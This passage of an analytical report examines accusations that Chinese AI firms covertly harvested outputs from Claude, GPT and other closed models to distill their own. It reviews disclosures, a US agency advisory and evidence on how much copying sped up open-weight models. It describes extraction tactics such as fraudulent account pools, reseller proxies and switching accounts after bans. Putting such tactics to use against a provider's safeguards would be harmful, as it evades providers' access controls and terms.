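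The two Alibaba figures overlap. The June letter covers 45 days, 36 of which fall inside the later period, so adding its 28.8 million exchanges to the later 151 million would count most of the letter's exchanges twice. The February figures can be added without double counting because Anthropic announced them before the earliest of the September periods began. Without the June letter, the total is about 206 million exchanges.

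The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how the Alibaba traffic changed. If the exchanges in the letter came at an even rate, about 23 million fell in May and early June. That leaves about 128 million for the following eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba may have sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic may have later traced to Alibaba some traffic that it had missed in June. The peak Anthropic reports, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, is consistent with either explanation.

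Summaries of these disclosures can mislead. In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, with headline totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The web version shows that these totals come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures. They leave out the September figures, although Alibaba's alone is more than three times as large. SCSP does warn that the figures are the provider's allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

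The totals are also a poor guide to who harvested most intensively, because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total for 2026 is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted DeepSeek for only two weeks, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

An exchange with Claude isn't necessarily a training example, either. Anthropic found that most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help build reinforcement learning environments for its models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, and says that Moonshot saved "at least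 a portion" of these exchanges. Xiaomi ran its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but did not serve Claude's answers to those customers.

The totals leave out some harvesting entirely. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic would have logged those conversations under the people who had them, and it gives no total for SenseTime. In February, Anthropic reported how much MiniMax had collected. In September it gave no new figure, only evidence that MiniMax was running a resale service for American models through a shell company.

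### Who was behind the traffic?

Anthropic's evidence of access is fairly good, as far as outsiders can tell. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence" using network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

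More evidence came in September from the content of the requests. The material DeepSeek passed on included a Chinese technology company's internal documents and live credentials for a Russian government database, sent by customers who thought they were using DeepSeek. It's hard to see how such requests would have reached Claude unless DeepSeek, or a service handling its traffic, had forwarded them.

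Showing how much a company harvested is harder than showing that it was involved. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users go through resellers, whose accounts carry requests from many customers. In February Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed harvesting with unrelated traffic. In September it found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An Alibaba programmer's ordinary coding requests would also have looked much like part of the campaign. Anthropic hasn't explained how it decided which requests came from whom, or how large the error might be.

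Anthropic has not published the records either. The same September report lists web domains and network addresses for a dating-app fraud so that others can look for them, but it gives no such list for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have good reasons for this, since details would help the harvesters avoid detection, but nobody outside the company can check the attributions.

Other companies' accounts lend some support. According to Lawfare, Google reported in February 2026 that an attack on Gemini had involved 100,000 queries. OpenAI's memo to Congress came in the same month.

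### Evidence of training

Anthropic could see more of the training than a provider normally can, because some of the accused companies used Claude to build the systems that processed Claude's answers. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could read the code and see what it was for.

Its wording suggests that the evidence is uneven. It states as fact that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline, and that the evidence "suggests" MiniMax set up its resale service to harvest outputs. It gives no examples of the data or code behind any of these claims.

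The clearest evidence that a large commercial developer trained on a rival's outputs is Elon Musk's testimony that xAI, his US company that makes the Grok models, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The admission was against Musk's interest, and as head of xAI he knows more about its training than an outsider could infer from traffic to OpenAI's models. His testimony doesn't establish how much text xAI used or whether it improved Grok. It also doesn't show that xAI used false accounts, so the case may be closer to a breach of terms than to the covert harvesting that Anthropic describes.

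### The joint advisory

The US government backed the accusations in early September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, but don't explain why they think so.

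The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the text than of how much their progress depended on it. Billions of tokens is also not a large amount, since Ai2's fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 alone had 20 billion and pretraining takes trillions.

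Anthropic's figures imply a much larger harvest. Interconnects' lower guess for the February campaigns was 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. Either the typical exchange was far shorter, or the agencies and Anthropic measured different things.

Lists of the teachers each company used are the most specific part of the advisory, and the list for DeepSeek does not fit its dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the model on which it built R1. The first version of V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed teachers did not exist yet:

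| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first and GPT-4.1 nano by the second.

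Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek kept releasing updates under the V3 name until December 2025, so GPT-5 could have helped train a late V3, though not by mid-2025. But DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, so no published version of R1 can have learned from Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The advisory contains too little detail to settle on an explanation, but a plausible one is that the agencies had records of which models DeepSeek's accounts used during 2025 and attached them to its two best-known products. If so, the list is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek had access to these models but poor evidence that it trained on their outputs.

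For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. None of them produces the long reasoning traces R1 is known for. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had been available since September 2024, but the agencies don't list it. The advisory is therefore weak evidence against DeepSeek's account of R1's reasoning in *Nature*, although DeepSeek may still have trained V3 on ordinary GPT-4o answers.

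Some of the agencies' other claims have similar problems. They say that MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version of M2 might explain the discrepancy. They list gpt-oss-20b as one of Moonshot's teacher models, but it is an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic, which owns Fable, says the campaigns targeted its Opus models.

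The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. So $5.6 million was not the full cost of building the model, whether or not DeepSeek harvested closed models' outputs.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

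When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused people working on Moonshot's behalf of being behind a "core cluster" of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning.

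Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It says the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

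The *s1* experiment showed that the number of reasoning traces can be a poor measure of their value. Sixteen thousand prompts could therefore matter, even though Anthropic's figure for Moonshot is far larger, at 23 million exchanges.

More importantly, Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, more than a week before the surge that OpenAI describes, so whatever the operators collected during the surge can't have gone into that version. OpenAI's account is evidence that someone gained access and may bear on later Kimi models, but it doesn't answer the question Brockman left open in July.

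Anthropic's September report makes the attribution to Moonshot more believable because it also describes Moonshot targeting a closed model's reasoning that same summer. The two accounts may not be fully independent, since American developers exchange information about such campaigns. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared details of this one with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

### Replies and interests

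The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the June letter. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) makes clear that when Alibaba said there was "no basis in fact or law", it was objecting to its designation by the US government as a Chinese military company. That quotation has circulated alongside the distillation story, and readers could easily mistake it for a denial.

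Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian. After Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company in July of large-scale covert distillation, Xian wrote sarcastically on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". They objected that officials had offered no justification, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The second objection is about whether harvesting is theft, and would apply even if Moonshot had done everything Kratsios alleged.

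Responding on behalf of Chinese companies, China's foreign ministry dismissed the joint advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry also called it groundless, but spent more of its statement defending distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't answer the allegation that Chinese companies used false accounts, and the ministry did not address any of the specific figures.

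Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain. In February Anthropic used its findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It said that rapid Chinese progress might look like evidence that the restrictions had failed, when that progress depended in part on American models. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with cheap Chinese open-weight models and would benefit if Washington acted against them. The White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing with trade on the agenda, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

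Anthropic's financial interest is less simple. It was preparing to go public when news of the Alibaba letter came out, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead. A company about to go public has little reason to exaggerate how easily a competitor can copy its product, though it does have a reason to blame theft for the competitor's success.

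Other American companies have the opposite interest. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells the chips that open-model developers buy, and Hugging Face hosts their models. Caixin also cites a Chinese compliance specialist who says that American developers have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Without a lawsuit, no court has ordered Anthropic to produce its logs or Alibaba to produce its training data.

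### Evidence of benefit

None of the disclosures measures how much the harvested text improved a Chinese model. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. This finding would make a benefit likely if the companies trained well on the exchanges they collected, but it can't show that they did.

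MiniMax's and Alibaba's behaviour is some evidence that they expected a benefit. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. After Anthropic banned one large pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. But a developer has to collect the text before it can find out whether it helps, so this behaviour doesn't show that either company benefited.

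SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates that the American lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the harvesting from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns they describe, and the gap widened while those campaigns were under way. Harvesting may still have helped, since the Chinese models might have fallen further behind without it. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores alone can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

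## How much of open models' progress comes from copying?

If closed developers had prevented all harvesting from the start, open-weight models would still have improved, because their developers also design better base models, buy chips and run their own reinforcement learning. The important question is how much later those models would have reached a given level of capability.

Suppose an open-weight model reached a certain level in May 2026, four months after the best closed model. Without text harvested from closed models, its developer might have reached that level in June 2026, meaning copying saved one month, or in May 2027, meaning it saved a year. The capability lag is four months in both cases. Several groups have measured the lag, but the time saved has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

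### How far behind open models are

The most careful estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

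The result depends on what counts as "not significantly better". Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the index, and it treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, so on the stricter test it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was already five months old. But K2.6's uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

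The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. It uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

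Other groups have measured narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open models lag using data from METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for hacking skills from the British government's AI institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

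| Ability tested | Open-weight model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch Capabilities Index) | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| General (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Length of task | leading models, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
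| Hacking (British institute) | leading models, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | leading models, September 2026 | about 7 months |

These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also delay releasing finished models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight Ergo 175 days behind Fable 5. Counting from the end of training instead of the release would make the lag 289 days.

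It isn't even clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate has risen slightly from three months, its average for January 2023 to October 2025. But Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era. OpenAI's first reasoning model kept its lead for 8.5 months, while Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months. They measure how long open models take to match the first model of each era, whereas Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the days just after a closed developer has pulled ahead again. SemiAnalysis also chose the eras and benchmarks itself, and its scoring ranks Kimi K3 above Fable 5, although its staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

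### Other ways to stay close

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs will tend to follow a few months behind it, but so will one that reads the rival's papers, hires its staff or buys the same chips and data a little later. The shortest lag Raschka gives for any model before 2026 is 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Meta had enormous computing power and isn't among the companies that Anthropic, OpenAI or the US agencies have accused, so a short lag can evidently occur without the covert harvesting they describe.

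One comparison in Raschka's data is consistent with a large effect from copying. The leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, even though Amazon has plenty of computing power. But Chinese developers differ from Amazon in other ways. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded days after K3's launch, Lambert and Brand describe Chinese teams of two or three hundred researchers all working on a single model. These companies have few paying customers, so they can use more of their chips for research. Lambert and Brand also believe the companies' chip supply grew considerably in late 2025 and early 2026, through smuggling, data centres in other countries and Chinese-made chips. They think the companies have begun buying training data from outside suppliers as well, though Brand admits nobody outside the companies knows how much that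 data matters.

### Making up for a tenfold shortage

The strongest claims about how much copying helps come from those accusing Chinese developers of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that companies harvesting outputs on an industrial scale see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training. They don't quantify either benefit. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than the companies collected can bring significant gains. This claim is more useful because Anthropic could test it by training models on Claude's outputs. But Anthropic doesn't give the size of the gain or say which model it tested, so the claim can't be used to estimate how many months copying saves.

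Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gets closer to an estimate by examining how developers with little computing power keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay considers three ways to compensate. The first is to invent better methods, but richer developers have an advantage there too, because most computing at AI companies goes into experiments.

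A poorer company could also copy published or rumoured ideas, which economists call spillovers. Ideas can spread quickly this way. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But richer companies read the poorer ones' papers too, so spillovers help both sides. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get everything they wanted from other people's ideas.

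According to the essay, training on a stronger model's outputs is the only one of the three likely to help poorer developers much more than rich ones. The evidence for how much it helps is thin, as the essay acknowledges. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's text, they reached scores on a science test that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining. Their scores on a mathematics test would have taken hundreds of times as much, or more. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch "weakly" concludes from such cases that copying can reduce the computing needed several-fold, though probably not by the full factor of ten.

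The Qwen students learned from R1's complete reasoning, which OpenAI and Google don't normally show their customers, so text from a closed model might save less. The students were also much smaller than today's leading models, and a trillion-weight student shouldn't be limited by its size as they were. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6% on the AIME, against R1's 79.8%, and the 1.5-billion-weight student scored 28.9%.

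A saving in computing can be converted into time if we know how fast a developer's effective computing power, meaning its chips and the efficiency of its methods together, is growing. If this doubles every d months and copying saves a factor of k, then without copying the developer would need an extra

delay = d × log₂ k months

to reach the same level. With a doubling time of six months, chosen only for illustration, a twofold saving is worth six months and a fourfold saving is worth a year. Even the lower figure is longer than Epoch's four-month lag. So if "several-fold" is right for the whole of training, copying matters a great deal. The formula gives much less if harvested text saves work in only one stage, and the most informed sceptics argue exactly that.

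### What comes after the first fine-tuning

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, posted *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* after K3's launch. Lambert agrees that Chinese developers fine-tune on text from Claude and GPT, typically on the order of a million prompts, which is why some of their models introduce themselves as Claude. But the fine-tuning only gets a new behaviour started. The developer then has its own model generate more examples, filters them, and runs reinforcement learning at great length. Fine-tuning once accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, but Lambert argues that the share that comes from copying has shrunk as reinforcement learning has grown.

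Lambert makes an exception for subjects that are new to a developer, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer with no good solutions of its own could take some from a closed model and build from there. On the podcast, Lambert guessed that this could gain a developer "a few months on a specific domain". That is about as long as the entire lag, even though Lambert is a sceptic. But the estimate applies to one subject at a time, and a developer already strong in mathematics and coding has less to gain in those subjects.

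Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people have "oversold" copying. Millidge makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The model learns from its own attempts, so text from a rival model can't replace them. That text can still help the model get started, since there is nothing to reinforce on a problem it never solves.

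Some arithmetic shows how much this is worth. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and has a 0.1% chance of success each time. The share of problems on which it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁶ = 1.6%

If fine-tuning on a closed model's solutions raises the chance to 5%, the share becomes 56%, and the model has something to learn from on most problems. A developer without those solutions could reach 63% by having the original model make 1,000 attempts at each problem, which takes about 60 times as much computation. It would need the extra computation only at first, because the success rate rises as the model learns. Millidge's claim that a developer doesn't need harvested text is therefore consistent with Epoch's claim that the text saves a lot of computing.

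Millidge's main evidence is an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper, in which the company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. The model learned to reason, though Millidge concedes that this was less efficient and the results were "slightly wonky". The base model could still have picked up chatbot answers from the web during pretraining. Microsoft has since deliberately developed reasoning from scratch in its own model, but Millidge doubts that it kept every reasoning trace out of the training data, because those could also have come from the web.

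If harvesting stopped, developers could also hire experts. American companies already spend billions of dollars on people who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese companies couldn't do the same. They use models instead because models are far cheaper and easier to manage. Zyphra also uses models this way, so Millidge knows the method firsthand but has a stake in its reputation.

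According to Lambert, researchers who build open datasets keep finding that the strongest model doesn't write the best training text. He says the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Qwen model, and many people have tried and failed to improve on it with stronger models. Lambert isn't sure that even Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter. If training on text from older open models works just as well, a developer would lose little without access to the newest Claude. But these failures come from researchers who publish their methods. Chinese companies may have solved the problem without publishing how, and Lambert suspects that they have at least made progress on it.

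Lambert also reasons that if copying were enough, other developers would easily have caught up with K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, since anyone can generate text with them. This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese models are nothing but copies. It doesn't show that copying contributes little, because K3's developer could have needed both harvested text and a great deal of skill.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagrees with Lambert. He argues that reinforcement learning makes closed models more useful because they can grade a student model's attempts. Lambert replies that a big run involves 20 to 40 million attempts, that sending them all to a model like Fable would be "insanely expensive" and slow, and that a developer's own grader might work just as well. Cost is a weaker objection than it sounds. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per attempt, a closed model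 would have to read between 200 billion and 1 trillion tokens. At the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra, that would cost $2 million to $10 million, plus a little for the grades. Long agentic tasks could cost several times more, but even that would be small next to the $2 billion Moonshot was reportedly trying to raise at the time. Speed and doubt about whether the grades would help are better reasons to think developers don't do this.

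A closed model may also speed up reinforcement learning by helping developers build the environments in which their own model attempts problems, a route that neither of them discusses. Lambert says the hardest part of this work is finding good problems and building those environments. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude to help build such environments. This doesn't involve training on Claude's answers, and Claude doesn't need to write or grade any attempts.

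### Kimi K3

These disagreements all came up in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest Chinese models before it. Moonshot said K3's performance approached Fable 5's. Vals AI, a testing company, ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis put it level with the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

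Within days, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Shen reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a "heist". The joint advisory repeated the accusation in September.

The dates matter more here than either side's statements, and sources disagree slightly about when K3 launched. Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave 15 July, the introduction to an English translation of the Chinese statement *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* gives 16 July, and AsiaOne gives 17 July.

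| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| about mid-June | The US government has Fable 5 withdrawn |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes public, by Xian's account |
| 15 to 17 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own service |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 23 July | Xian replies |
| 27 July | Planned release of K3's weights |
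| September | The joint advisory repeats the accusation |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro |

Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, counting from 1 July, presumably when Fable 5 returned. Fable 5 first launched on 9 June, 36 to 38 days before K3 came out. Because it was withdrawn for part of that time, Moonshot had roughly three weeks to collect its answers before K3's release.

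That is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped most of K3. Moonshot says the model includes two significant architecture changes, which it must have settled before pretraining began. Epoch's essay uses three months as a rough figure for a single training run, and a 2.8-trillion-weight model is unlikely to have taken much less. So Moonshot had almost certainly finished or nearly finished pretraining by the time Fable 5 became available. Fine-tuning is much quicker, and Moonshot could have trained K3 on some of Fable 5's answers near the end. Brand noticed that DeepSeek was updating a preview of its own model every day that July, so developers evidently keep changing a model until shortly before release. But Lambert argues that such fine-tuning comes at the start of a long process, and that Fable 5 therefore "likely had no impact" on K3.

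Copying from Fable isn't needed to explain K3's scores either. Counting Raschka's 95-day lag back from 27 July gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On that index, K3 reached a level that closed models had reached almost seven weeks before Fable 5 appeared. British and American government testers also found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That fits the idea that K3 didn't inherit Fable's full range of abilities, but closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a copier would have had less hacking text to learn from.

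None of this clears Moonshot of copying earlier models. Several versions of Claude Opus and GPT came out between the autumn of 2025 and May 2026, early enough to help with K3's fine-tuning, and Anthropic says Moonshot's harvesting targeted Opus. Oddly, the agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models includes none of these versions. It skips from models released in 2025 to Fable 5, the least likely teacher given its release date. If Kratsios and the agencies had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Opus, Xian's reply would not have answered the accusation.

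The White House also undercut its own explanation when an official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official is right, extra computing power accounts for some of the progress that the government attributes to copying. Shen reports that some of the researchers who doubted the accusation also pointed to K3's technical innovations.

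The objection about timing doesn't apply to K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out almost five months after Fable 5's launch, which left plenty of time to collect Fable's outputs, fine-tune on them and do reinforcement learning. Lambert said in July that Fable's outputs could help future models. K3.1 Pro's lag at release was a month shorter than K3's, which could be due to copying or to ordinary improvement in Moonshot's methods.

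### The missing experiment

A fair test would start with one base model and one training recipe, and make several copies that differ only in the text used for the first fine-tuning. One copy would be trained on a closed model's outputs, another on the same number of tokens from an open-weight model, and a third on the base model's own best attempts, selected by an automatic checker. The last two are needed because a developer cut off from Claude would use other training data instead. All the copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with equal computation, and be scored on tests that none of the developers had seen.

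The researchers would have to compare the copies before and after reinforcement learning. If Lambert and Millidge are right, a large difference after fine-tuning should mostly disappear by the end of reinforcement learning. If it persists or grows, the agencies have a much better case.

The researchers could then convert the result into months. Moonshot's K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on Epoch's index in November 2025, and K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a rise of 6 points in 5.4 months. At that pace, a difference of 3 points between the copies would mean that closed-model text had saved Moonshot a little under three months. The researchers would need several training runs for each kind of text, because Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 alone spans almost 11 points. Comparing near-identical models on the same tests would remove some of that noise.

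Brand poses almost the same test, asking what training on text from the latest Claude adds over training on text from an open model two generations older when everything else stays the same. Brand doesn't expect to see the test in a paper. A company that had harvested Claude's text would have to reveal how it did so. Closed developers don't have that problem because they can use their own outputs. Anthropic, for example, could run the experiment on an open-weight base model. Publishing the size of the gains, and how much of them remained after reinforcement learning, would answer a good part of the question.

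## What happens when an open-weight model becomes the next teacher?

A developer can download an open-weight model to use as a teacher, run it on their own computers, save its answers and train a student on them, just as they would with text from ChatGPT or Claude. They need no account, and no request passes through anyone else's service. If the open-weight model had itself learned from a closed one, the closed model's developer can't see this new round of training and has no customer to ban. DeepSeek showed how well this can work in January 2025, when it published R1 together with six student models trained on its outputs.

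### R1's six students

DeepSeek trained all six models on the same 804,745 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of its *Nature* paper. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. An unfinished version of R1 attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek also used the whole set to train the finished R1, although people often describe the set as R1's output.

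The students got supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Started from | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
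| Qwen student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek emphasizes the smallest student, which it says beat "the best closed-source models" at mathematics. The student did beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher, with 79.2% on the AIME. The student was also well behind GPT-4o on science and code.

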